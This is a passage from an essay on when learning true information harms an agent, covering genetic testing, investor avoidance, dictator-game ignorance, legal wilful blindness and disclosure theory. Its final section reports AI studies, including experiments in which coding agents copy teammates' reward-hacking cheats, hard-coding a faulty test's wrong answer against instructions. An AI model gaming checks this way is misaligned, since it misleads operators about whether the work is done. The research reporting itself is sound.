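With p = 0.5, Ω = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, this is −0.1, on a scale where a healthy life is worth 1 more than a well-planned life with the disease. With δ = 0.1, it is +0.1. The model shows that refusing the test could be best for someone who gets enough pleasure from hope. It doesn't show that refusing was best for the people in the study, because the study recorded their beliefs and choices but not their happiness.

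Some of the people Oster studied may not have been choosing their beliefs. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease can damage the parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own symptoms. They describe another study in which half of the known carriers who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. In Oster's data, people with the clearest signs were the most likely to report no risk, which fits brain damage better than the model. These findings may therefore not apply to diseases that don't affect the brain.

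### Investors who look away

Many investors check their accounts less often when they expect bad news, a habit known as the ostrich effect. Nachum Sicherman and colleagues (2016) found that online logins to American retirement accounts fell by 9.5% after market declines. But Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues (2014) found that a sample of British investors checked more often after both good and bad days.

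Looking at returns less often can make an investor better off. Suppose a share index grows by 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. If its daily changes are independent, it will fall on about 49% of days but in only about 32% of years. Someone who hates losses may sell after seeing too many of them. In a 1997 experiment by Richard Thaler and colleagues, people who saw the results of simulated investments every month put about 40% of their money into the fund that behaved like shares, while people who saw yearly results put in about 70%. In Chicago Booth Review's *When Should You Choose to Be Ignorant?* (2026), the psychologist Jane Risen gives this as an example of avoidance that can be perfectly rational.

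However, checking once a year is different from looking away whenever the market falls. An investor about to retire who stops looking during a crash may not notice that they need to change their plans. A fixed schedule prevents overreaction without making what the investor learns depend on their mood.

### Moral wiggle room

In a dictator game, one person alone decides how much money they and a partner each receive. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people in this position would avoid learning how their choice affected the partner. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid $5. In one version, A gave the partner $1 and B gave them $5. In the other, the partner's amounts were reversed, so A was better for both people.

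When choosers knew they were in the first version, 14 of 19 gave up a dollar to choose B. A second group knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but could click a button to find out which one they were in. In this group, 44% chose without clicking, and only 6 of the 16 who were in the first version chose B.

These are small groups, but many later experiments found the same thing. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. According to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, 55% made the generous choice when everyone was told the consequences, compared with 39% when people could avoid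 finding out. Those who chose to find out made the generous choice seven percentage points more often than those who were simply told.

These averages allow a rough estimate of what the avoiders would have done if told. If 60% of people looked and 62% of them were generous, they account for about 37 of the 39 points, so hardly any of the avoiders were generous. But for 55% to be generous when everyone knows, about 44% of the avoiders would have to be generous when told. The averages come from separate analyses, and the estimate assumes that people who looked would have acted the same way if someone had told them. Still, it suggests that many avoiders would feel obliged to be generous if they knew.

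Some people may stay ignorant because they didn't think to click for the information. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In one experiment, that share fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, instead of staying ignorant by default. But people readily clicked when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse for a selfish choice, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Grossman and Hua also mention people who avoided the information to commit themselves to being generous, though this was rare and often disappeared after small changes to the experiment.

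### When children start to avoid information

Young children seem to want to know everything. Santhanagopalan, Risen and Kinzler (2025), in *Becoming an Ostrich*, studied 320 American children aged 5 to 10 to find out when this changes. In one task, they asked the children whether they wanted to watch a video about why a particular sweet was bad for their teeth. The University of Chicago's *Origins of the 'Ostrich Effect'* reports that older children were happy to learn this about their least favourite sweet but not about their favourite.

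The researchers also gave children a version of the dictator game with stickers as prizes. Older children were more likely to avoid finding out how many stickers the other child would get, and then took the bucket that was better for themselves. Five- and six-year-olds didn't avoid the information, but Risen says they would often take more for themselves even when they knew it was bad for the other child. Avoidance seems to begin when children want both to get more and to seem fair.

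The youngest children, aged five and six, turned down news that would upset them when the researchers described the task as a "happiness game", but wanted to hear everything when it was a "curiosity game". So they could predict how news would make them feel, but didn't usually take this into account.

In one exception to the general pattern, children became more willing as they got older to find out that they had done badly on a test. Santhanagopalan suggests this is because schools teach them that they can improve with effort. If so, children are more willing to hear bad news when they think they can do something about it.

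### Expected and measured distress

People who avoid bad news are predicting how it would make them feel, and they often expect to feel worse than they would. In 1999, Sieff, Dawes and Loewenstein compared how people taking an HIV test expected to feel five weeks after the result with how others felt at that point. Those who had tested positive were less distressed than the first group expected to be after a positive result.

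Studies of Huntington's testing also found less lasting distress than many had feared. Wiggins and colleagues (1992) followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme. After a year, people who had learned their risk was higher were less depressed and had a greater sense of well-being than people whose risk remained uncertain. But severe reactions do occur. Almqvist and colleagues (1999) collected reports on 4,527 people who had taken a predictive test and found that 44, or about 1%, had attempted suicide, died by suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. All five who died already had signs of the disease.

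But these people had chosen to be tested and usually received counselling. Those who refuse may do so because they would cope badly with the result, and nobody can ethically force them to take the test to see whether they would. The studies are therefore good evidence that people who want to know can usually cope with the result, but weaker evidence that everyone else should find out.

Knowing early also has benefits to weigh against any distress. Carriers can make better decisions about savings, work and children, and can join clinical trials. People who know they are carriers make different choices, which suggests that the information is useful to them. The benefits are greater where early treatment can prevent a disease, and Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test.

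These benefits can change as treatments improve. In September 2025, the company uniQure reported that a high dose of its gene therapy had slowed Huntington's by 75% over three years, based on 12 patients and a comparison group from outside the trial. If such a treatment proves effective and works best before symptoms appear, carriers who refuse the test will lose much more than Oster's participants did.

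Someone who declines a test can take it later, but they can't unlearn a result. This favours waiting when there is nothing to decide yet. The argument is much weaker for someone about to have children, because the result may be of little use to them afterwards. It also does little to justify repeatedly postponing a check-up for a treatable disease. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Unearthing the Nature of Knowing*, Santhanagopalan suggests that people who do this ask themselves why, since people often put short-term comfort ahead of long-term benefit without noticing.

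### The right not to know

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 entitles people to information about their own health but requires others to respect their wish not to be informed. UNESCO adopted a similar principle for genetic tests in the same year. The ethicist Roberto Andorno (2004) bases this right not to know on autonomy, or people's control over their own lives. If competent adults can decide whether to have an operation, they should also be able to decide whether to live with a prediction of their death. Andorno thinks people have to claim the right explicitly and that it can give way when others are at risk of serious harm.

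Critics think autonomy counts against choosing not to know. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that people can't direct their own lives if they lack crucial information about them. Rosamond Rhodes argued in 1998 that anyone who expects others to respect their autonomy has a duty to make informed choices, especially when those choices affect relatives.

The critics are right that ignorance can leave someone with less control over their future, but that doesn't entitle others to impose the information, just as no one may force a person to exercise because it would give them more freedom. Rhodes's point about relatives is harder to answer. Suppose a man's father has Huntington's, and the man doesn't want to know whether he has inherited it. His adult daughter has a 25% risk and wants to take the test. If she has inherited the variant from his side of the family, he must have it too,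 and he may find it hard not to notice her reaction. His right not to know doesn't plausibly let him veto her test, but it does give her and her doctors a reason to try to keep the result from him.

Sometimes doctors can separate the useful part of the information from the distressing part. Some clinics test embryos for Huntington's and transfer only unaffected ones, without telling the parents whether any embryos were affected. The parents can avoid passing on the disease without learning whether either of them has it.

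### Ignorance as an excuse

The person who refuses a Huntington's test and the person who doesn't click the button both avoid free information, but for different reasons. One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether someone would still prefer not to know if everyone, including themselves, would judge them as though they knew. Someone who is afraid of learning that they will become ill would still refuse the test, because they weren't looking for an excuse. Someone who avoids clicking so that they can take the extra dollar without feeling selfish would no longer have a reason to avoid the information.

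Ignorance may serve both of them, judged by the learner's own goals. If the chooser wants only $6 and a clear conscience, not clicking is a good way to get them. But if the chooser also cares about the partner, as many avoiders seem to, not clicking risks costing the partner $4 for an extra $1.

It isn't always clear which goals should count. Risen notes that people who avoid seeing a dessert's calorie count would often choose differently if they saw it. This could mean they are wrong to avoid the number, or that they would be wrong to let it spoil a birthday cake.

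Under a doctrine called wilful blindness, criminal and patent law in the United States treat some people who don't know a fact as though they did. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer from a model sold abroad, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. The company met both conditions, so it couldn't use its ignorance of the patent as a defence.

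The doctrine covers fewer cases than the moral objection to making excuses. A chooser in the dictator game thinks there is only a 50% chance of hurting the partner, which is probably too low for the doctrine to apply, and has no legal duty to be generous anyway.

The two conditions also leave out motive. A courier may strongly suspect that a package contains drugs but not open it because the sender has threatened to kill him if he does. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in 1994 that people should count as wilfully ignorant only if they avoid the truth to escape blame. This would exclude the courier, but prosecutors may find it hard to prove why someone didn't look.

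Choosing not to know can start out harmless and become an excuse. A school bus driver at risk of Huntington's but without symptoms can reasonably refuse the test, since even a carrier may have many years of safe driving left. If she notices that her hands have begun to jerk and avoids seeing a doctor so that she can keep driving, she is endangering the children, and not knowing the diagnosis doesn't excuse her.

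## How can an agent judge a fact harmful before learning it?

The student who skips an aptitude test and the man who never takes the Huntington's test both have to choose before they know the result. They would normally have to learn a fact to check whether it would harm them.

Buyers of information have a similar problem. They want to inspect information before paying for it, but have no reason to pay once they have seen it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, trace this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, distinguish the value of information to someone who has seen it from its value beforehand, which is an average over everything it might turn out to be. A good safety rating is worth nothing to the car buyer, who would have bought the car anyway, while a bad one is worth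 about 13. Before seeing the rating, the buyer knows only the average value, 4.1.

Thinking about whether to look can also give the answer away. Suppose someone has recorded a match to watch later, and a friend calls. If she decides not to pick up because he only calls when their team has won, she has already learned the result. An agent can reduce this risk by considering what kind of question it faces and how answers to similar questions have affected it, without looking for clues to this particular answer.

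### A procedure

An agent could decide as follows.

1. Name the route by which learning the fact would do harm.
2. Estimate the harm and the benefit over all the possible answers.
3. Look for a remedy that costs less than ignorance.
4. If there isn't one, defer learning the fact, or decline it if no later time would be better.

The most familiar ways that learning a fact can harm an agent are through distress, her own mistakes and other people's reactions. She can use Bostrom's typology as a checklist for less obvious ones. For example, a blackmailer can't threaten someone who doesn't know he has compromising material on her, so finding out makes her vulnerable to his threats. Two people who cooperate because they expect to meet again may stop if they learn which meeting will be their last.

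How learning a fact would harm an agent determines which remedies can work. Better reasoning might help someone who overreacts to bad news, but not the blackmailer's victim. An agent that can't identify any way that learning the fact would harm it should usually learn it.

The estimate in step 2 has to include the answers the agent isn't worried about. Suppose there is a 5% chance of news that would lower someone's utility by 40 units and a 95% chance of news that would bring relief and raise it by 3. She may think mostly about the 5%, but learning the news has an expected value of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 40 = 0.85, so she should find out.

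### Remedies that cost less than ignorance

Sometimes the best remedy is to learn more. In an example adapted from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, someone is choosing between rice and legumes. Boiled legumes are healthier than rice, but raw ones are toxic. If they learn only that rice is unhealthy, they may eat the legumes raw. If they also learn that legumes are toxic, they will go back to rice. They make the best choice only once they know that boiling removes the toxins.

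Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe a forecaster with a credence of 0.1 in some event. One fact would raise it to 0.4, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, would then lower it to 0.2. Judged by the fully informed credence of 0.2, the forecaster's expected Brier inaccuracy is 0.17 with neither fact, 0.20 with only the first and 0.16 with both. A seller who is paid by how much a fact seems to help has a reason not to disclose the second one.

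The table compares four other remedies.

| Remedy | What the agent learns | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser information | Only the part it needs | The useful part can't be separated from the harmful part |
| Trusted intermediary | Only what to do | The advice gives the fact away, or the intermediary is unreliable |
| Sealed answer | Nothing until a set time | Someone can open it early |
| Prior commitment | Everything | The agent can't bind itself, or the news itself is what hurts |

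Cryptographers have developed an extreme form of coarse information, the zero-knowledge proof. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, explain that one person can use such a proof to convince another that a number is the product of two primes without revealing the primes. The second person learns nothing else that she couldn't have worked out efficiently on her own. An employee could similarly check that a colleague has a password without learning it, so she wouldn't become a suspect if it leaked. These proofs require a precisely stated claim, and researchers are still trying to extend them to informal claims.

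An intermediary can learn the fact and pass on only what the agent needs, as a clinic does when it transfers healthy embryos without telling the parents about the others. The agent has to instruct the intermediary carefully. If someone at risk of Huntington's asks her doctor to call only with good news, she will work out the bad news if no call comes.

A computer program can inspect a fact for someone and then delete it, which a human intermediary can't choose to do. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated market in which AI agents inspect information for buyers and can then delete it, so sellers can safely let them look. Buyers got better results when their agents could inspect the information first. Schlegel and Sun argue that secure hardware could prove to outsiders that a program has deleted information, though researchers have found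 ways to attack such hardware.

Physicists at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, hid the result from themselves while measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. They wanted to avoid unconsciously steering their analysis towards an expected result. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) explains that they ran the main clock at a secretly altered rate, and that only two people outside the collaboration knew the true rate.

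Each analysis group also hid its result from itself. According to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), the group chose a phrase, and a program turned it into a shift that the group never saw, usually of no more than 24 parts per million. Once finished, the groups all switched to one shared secret shift to compare their results. They removed this shift and learned the true clock rate only after deciding to publish. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) gives the experiment's final uncertainty as 127 parts per billion, so a hidden shift could be almost 200 times as large. The physicists could therefore check nearly all their work without knowing whether they would like the answer.

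### Why deferring often beats declining

If no remedy makes a fact safe to learn now, it may still be safe to learn later. As with the Huntington's test, an agent can put off learning the fact but can seldom unlearn it.

Suppose a novelist is halfway through a draft, and a friend has written comments on it. Reading them now would be worth 10 to her, because she could use them in the second half. But there is a 20% chance that they would discourage her so much that she stopped writing for months, a loss of 30. If she finishes the draft first, the comments will be worth only 8, because she will have more to rewrite, but they will no longer stop her from writing.

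If the comments have a 20% chance of discouraging her, reading them now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, reading them later is worth 8, and never reading them is worth 0. If that chance is p instead, she should read them now only if 10 − 30p is more than 8, so p must be below about 7%.

If she forgot that she could wait, she would read the comments now and lose half of their potential value to her. If p were 40%, reading them now would be worth −2, so she would refuse to read them at all, even though waiting would still be worth 8.

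If the novelist waits, she may never read the comments. If s is the chance that she does, waiting is worth 8s, which is less than the value of reading them now, 4, if s is below one half. She may also be less ready than she expects. If reading the comments after she finishes the draft still carries a chance r of losing 30, waiting is worth 8 − 30r. This is better than reading them now if r is below about 13%, and better than never reading them if r is below about 27%. An agent that defers should therefore set a date or a condition in advance, and preferably ask someone to hold it to that.

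Genetic clinics build delays into predictive testing. In the Dutch programme described in *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?*, people waited about four weeks between their first consultations and the blood test, and about four more for the result. *Recommendations for pre-symptomatic genetic testing for hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis*, an Italian consensus statement on an inherited disease that damages the nerves and heart, suggests leaving about a month between counselling and the decision to take the test. It also recommends letting people postpone or decline the result after they have taken the test.

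Digital records can make it harder for patients to put off learning a test result. *Predictive testing for Huntington's disease in a digital age* discusses a Danish plan to release all laboratory results to patients automatically, including genetic ones, and recommends ways to protect the counselling process. Under such a system, a patient who wanted to wait might have to avoid their medical record.

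### What a refusal gives away

An agent's refusal to learn a fact can be evidence about that fact, even for the agent. Suppose a man overspends in half of all months. He puts off opening his bank statement in 60% of those months and in 10% of the others. When he notices that he is putting it off, he should be 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%, confident that he has overspent. He therefore gets most of the bad news without the figures that would help him respond.

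Other people can draw similar conclusions. Economists have studied this mainly in firms deciding whether to disclose what they know about their products. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, explain the standard argument. Customers treat all silent firms alike, so the best of them gains by disclosing its quality. This lowers the average quality of the firms still silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on until only the worst firm has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.

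Refusals to find something out can unravel in the same way if people already have some idea of the answer. Suppose three people are selling similar cars. A sound car is worth $1,000 and a faulty one nothing, and the sellers privately put the chance of a fault at 10%, 50% and 90%. Each can have a free public inspection. If all three refuse, buyers will pay $500, the average value of the cars. But the seller with the 10% risk expects $900 from an inspection, so she agrees to one. The other two cars are worth $300 on average, so the seller with the 50% risk, who expects $500 from an inspection, agrees as well. Buyers can then infer that anyone who still refuses has the car with the 90% risk. If the sellers had no private information, refusing would reveal nothing.

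In practice, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues ran an experiment with 324 people in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Senders revealed the number more than 90% of the time when it was 4 or 5, but only 44.5% of the time when it was 2 and 11% when it was 1. In a version with numbers up to 10, receivers who were told nothing guessed 3.4 on average, while the withheld numbers averaged 2.6. Receivers who saw the true number after every round of the original game became more suspicious of silence, so people may come to trust an agent less if it keeps refusing.

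*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that unravelling can also stop early if people who stay silent might simply not know the fact. This gives people a reason to stay ignorant. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, in which sellers may choose not to test their products so that nobody can later demand the results.

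However, others have to believe the ignorance is real. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) models someone, such as a seller, who would like to promise not to gather evidence about her product. If buyers can't see whether she gathers any, and evidence is cheap enough, she has the same problem as Alice, who couldn't prove to Bob that she hadn't looked.

The best protection is a policy that doesn't depend on the answer. The man could open every bank statement on the day it arrives, so that he never learns anything from a delay. A firm that never comments on rumours, true or false, reveals nothing by refusing to comment on one. But such a policy has to cover welcome answers too, so the firm can't deny a false rumour that is hurting it.

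### Harms the agent hasn't thought of

Because the procedure starts by naming a route, it can't catch a harm the agent has never thought of. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that an agent that doesn't know what kind of information is on offer needs a prior over how the offer came about. In practice, it can use the source's record. If 2% of a newsletter's items have each lowered a reader's utility by 20 units and the rest have each raised it by 1, she can expect the next item to be worth about 0.6 units without knowing its topic.

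She can also learn in stages, reading the title first, then a summary, then the whole item. At each stage she can stop if she notices a danger she had overlooked, although sometimes reading the title alone is enough to harm her.

The mere possibility of some unknown harm is not a good reason to refuse a fact, because refusing could also do harm the agent hasn't thought of.

### The cost of judging

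Judging facts takes time and effort that the agent could use for something else. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a theory of when thinking is worthwhile. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the value of a computation as how much it can be expected to improve the agent's decision, minus the value of the time and effort it takes. When no further computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. Russell and Wefald recognised that finding the best possible sequence of computations is too hard to be practical, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that an agent can still do better by giving some thought to what is worth computing than by giving it none.

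The full procedure isn't worth the effort for most facts. Suppose one fact in a thousand would cause a loss of 30 units, and a check would always catch it. The check would save an average of 0.03 units per fact, so it would be wasteful if the effort it took outweighed that saving. An agent therefore needs easily noticed warning signs to decide when to think harder. One is a negotiation in progress, since the other side may react to what the agent knows. Another is a source that wants something from the agent.

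An agent can also wrongly ignore a valuable fact if it makes only a quick check of whether the fact would change its credence in the thing it cares about. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a safe contains a number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1 million. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and there is time to try only about a million combinations. Someone who learns the first 20 digits of the combination still thinks every number equally likely, so by the usual calculation the digits are worthless. But they cut the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million, which raises the expected value of trying to open the safe from about $1 to $1 million.

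Saving effort can also distort an agent's beliefs. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) show that if each piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, a rational agent will eventually stop reading. Two people who start with slightly different opinions may then stop at different points in the same evidence, convinced of opposite conclusions. So an agent that has stopped reading because it feels sure should remember that it might have felt differently if the evidence had come in another order.

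### Telling caution from self-serving avoidance

An agent that estimates for itself how harmful a fact would be can easily talk itself into avoiding whatever it would rather not hear. One test is whether it would decline to learn the fact whichever answer it expected. A judge who refuses to look at a defendant's criminal record should refuse whether she expects a long record or a clean one. A manager who reads complaints about a rival but thinks it unfair to read complaints about a friend is probably protecting the friend.

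This test isn't conclusive. Someone who dreads a Huntington's result might agree to learn it if she were almost certain that it would be negative, but that doesn't make her fear an excuse. Failing the test is therefore only a reason to get a second opinion.

A more revealing test is what the agent does once a remedy removes the harm it was worried about. A reviewer who says knowing the author's name would bias him should be willing to learn it once he has submitted his review. If the novelist finishes her draft and still won't read the comments, she was probably worried about more than losing heart halfway through.

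The agent should also ask who benefits from its ignorance. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He considers letting outsiders help decide which research is too dangerous to pursue, because scholars tend to favour their own fields. An individual can likewise consult someone who has nothing to gain from the decision.

An agent can even avoid learning a fact while still looking at the evidence, by first making that evidence uninformative. Bostrom describes students who put off studying until the night before an exam so that a bad mark won't show that they lack ability.

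A written record can help an agent notice if it puts off learning too many facts. When it defers a fact, it can write down what harm it expects and when it will learn the fact, then later compare this with what happened. If the deferred facts usually turn out to be harmless, it may be deferring too many. But the delay may have made them harmless, so when little is at stake, the agent should sometimes learn the fact straight away and see whether the harm it predicted occurs.

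## When does true information make AI systems perform or behave worse?

People can seldom find out how a decision would have gone if they hadn't known a particular fact, but researchers can test this in an AI system by giving it the same task many times, with and without the fact. Most of these tests have used language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond to the text they receive.

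Extra information can make AI models less accurate, bias their judgements of other work and lead them to break rules. The strongest models are now hard to distract on average, but they aren't clearly better than weaker ones at resisting bias or avoiding rule-breaking. Not all the information in the experiments was true, and the harm often fell on the people using the system.

### Irrelevant text

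In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant information to arithmetic problems could make language models much worse at solving them. An agent that met the assumptions of Good's theorem would have ignored the additions. The models were more like the people who did worse on the college question after seeing the full diagram.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied how this happens in five small, older models. Before it answers, a model scores every possible next word, and a higher score makes a word more likely. The table shows how adding a sentence before "The capital of Germany is" changed the score of "Berlin" in their main example.

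| Added sentence | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers is true, but it did nearly as much damage as the false one about Munich. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to a small set of components inside the model. When irrelevant text came first, these components attended partly to it and supported the right answer less. If the model's goal is to answer correctly, the sentences about computers are harmful information in the strict sense, although a lower score doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

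Irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles what the model has to find. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, had small models find a fact in a long text. Neutral filler left their accuracy at 97–100%, but statements in the same format as the fact cut it to 11–21%. Real documents can have a similar effect. In a test described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model of that name, documents that didn't contain the answer lowered the model's scores by 30–40% compared with no documents, though training on such cases cut the loss to 10%.

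In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether stronger models still benefit from having less to read. One test scatters a few facts, such as which room someone is in, through passages from old books. Arjmandi cut the text to as little as a quarter of its length but kept every relevant fact. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Model | Full text | Shortened text |
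|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |

Only the two weaker models clearly improved. GPT-5.5 had little room to do better, but Opus 4.7 still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so distraction doesn't seem to have been its main problem. Many old books are fiction, so this isn't purely a test of true information. *QMFOL* (2026) reports a similar trend for irrelevant statements in logic puzzles. One exception was Qwen3.5-27B, which reasoned better than DeepSeek V3.2 but was easier to distract.

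A model's average score can stay stable while its accuracy on individual questions changes a lot. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words (a token is a word or part of one) before questions from four tests. GPT-5.5's average score on each test changed by at most 0.9 points. But in one of the tests, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5, 26 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Mistral Large 3. Accuracy rose on other questions, which kept the averages fairly steady.

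Real web pages made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, as did made-up words, which are neither true nor false. In the main tests, the models did little or no reasoning before answering. Letting GPT-5.4 reason even a little greatly reduced this instability.

But more reasoning doesn't always help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models reasoned for longer and were less accurate when irrelevant text resembled the question. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes an experiment that put Shakespeare's plays before math problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, long irrelevant text of this kind can make models reason less and do worse.

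Long inputs also cause problems other than distraction. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported that 18 models became less reliable as their inputs grew. More recent tests suggest that models now have less trouble finding a fact than combining many of them. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall held fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but models got worse at keeping track of a changing situation. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), Tran and Saparov asked eight models whether a chain of citations connected two papers. When the chain was 16 papers long, the two GPT-5.6 models did no better than guessing, although every link was in the text. The type of irrelevant text around the links made no consistent difference.

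### Knowing who wrote something

Developers often use language models as judges, for example to score answers or research papers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how authorship labels affected ten of these models. Each model chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200, so writing style could not reveal who had made a selection. The models then scored the selections blind, on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with others it had scored about equally, and the judge scored them again with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of these labels were true.

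Judges rated the same selection about 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true. With true labels, they gave their own selections about 4.9 on average and other selections about 4.5, though they had rated both equally without labels. This bias harms anyone who relies on the scores, and it harms the judge too if its goal is to score accurately.

This bias shows little sign of shrinking as models improve. The gap between the two labels was 0.64 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 0.3 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It was smallest, at 0.19, for Llama 4 Maverick, which barely distinguished good selections from bad ones.

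*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They marked four of Popov's own texts out of 10, under filenames that named no author or credited Sergey (Popov's real first name), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Crediting an AI model changed the average mark by only 0.1–0.2 points, and Sonnet gave higher marks. Effects on single texts were larger, and Sonnet gave a piece about Welsh chess 0.77 points more when the filename credited a rival model than when it named no author.

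Most of those labels were false, since Popov had written everything. In a second study, the three models graded their own texts. Gemini scored its texts 0.16 points higher under the true label than under a rival's name, while the other two models gave nearly the same scores under either label.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that models reviewing papers favoured prestigious institutions and senior researchers, sometimes in their underlying scores even when the final ratings looked neutral. This isn't necessarily a mistake, for models or for human reviewers, because an author's record can be evidence of quality. That doesn't justify what the judges in Chae's experiment did, since they had already rated the selections equally.

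The mix of examples shown to an AI judge can also skew its verdicts. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a model a few sample verdicts before it judged answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were acceptances, the model's acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points higher on one test and 20 on another. Samples that were mostly rejections did not cause a comparable drop. A set of examples can therefore mislead a judge even if every verdict in it is correct.

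### Seeing a teammate cheat

Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn reward hacking from each other. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

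When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained an accepted cheat. The information was true, because the record showed what teammates had really submitted. In many later experiments, Vaid planted the record, using code from a real cheater.

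Telling agents the truth about how their work will be graded can lead them to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. One explanation is that agents take this as permission.

Another explanation is that agents learn a method that works from the record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Both explanations seem partly right.

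The effect could carry over to a new task. When agents were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the other, nobody copied the planted cheater, so the spread depended heavily on the task. The experiment controlled the planted cheater's position but not which other agents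 had cheating neighbours, so the gap between agents with and without such neighbours is weaker causal evidence than the results of the experiments that changed only the record.

More true information could undo some of the damage. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, only 20% cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% still cheated if the record labeled it as accepted.

The operator is worse off, because the code is deliberately wrong. Whether the agent is worse off depends on its goals, as it did for people in the dictator game. The information helps an agent that only wants to pass the tests, but it leads an agent that wants to follow its instructions to break them.

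Outside Vaid's experiments, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that also spread among agents, who were working on mathematical proofs and had a shared library of accepted work. Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents that shared exploits on a message board probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

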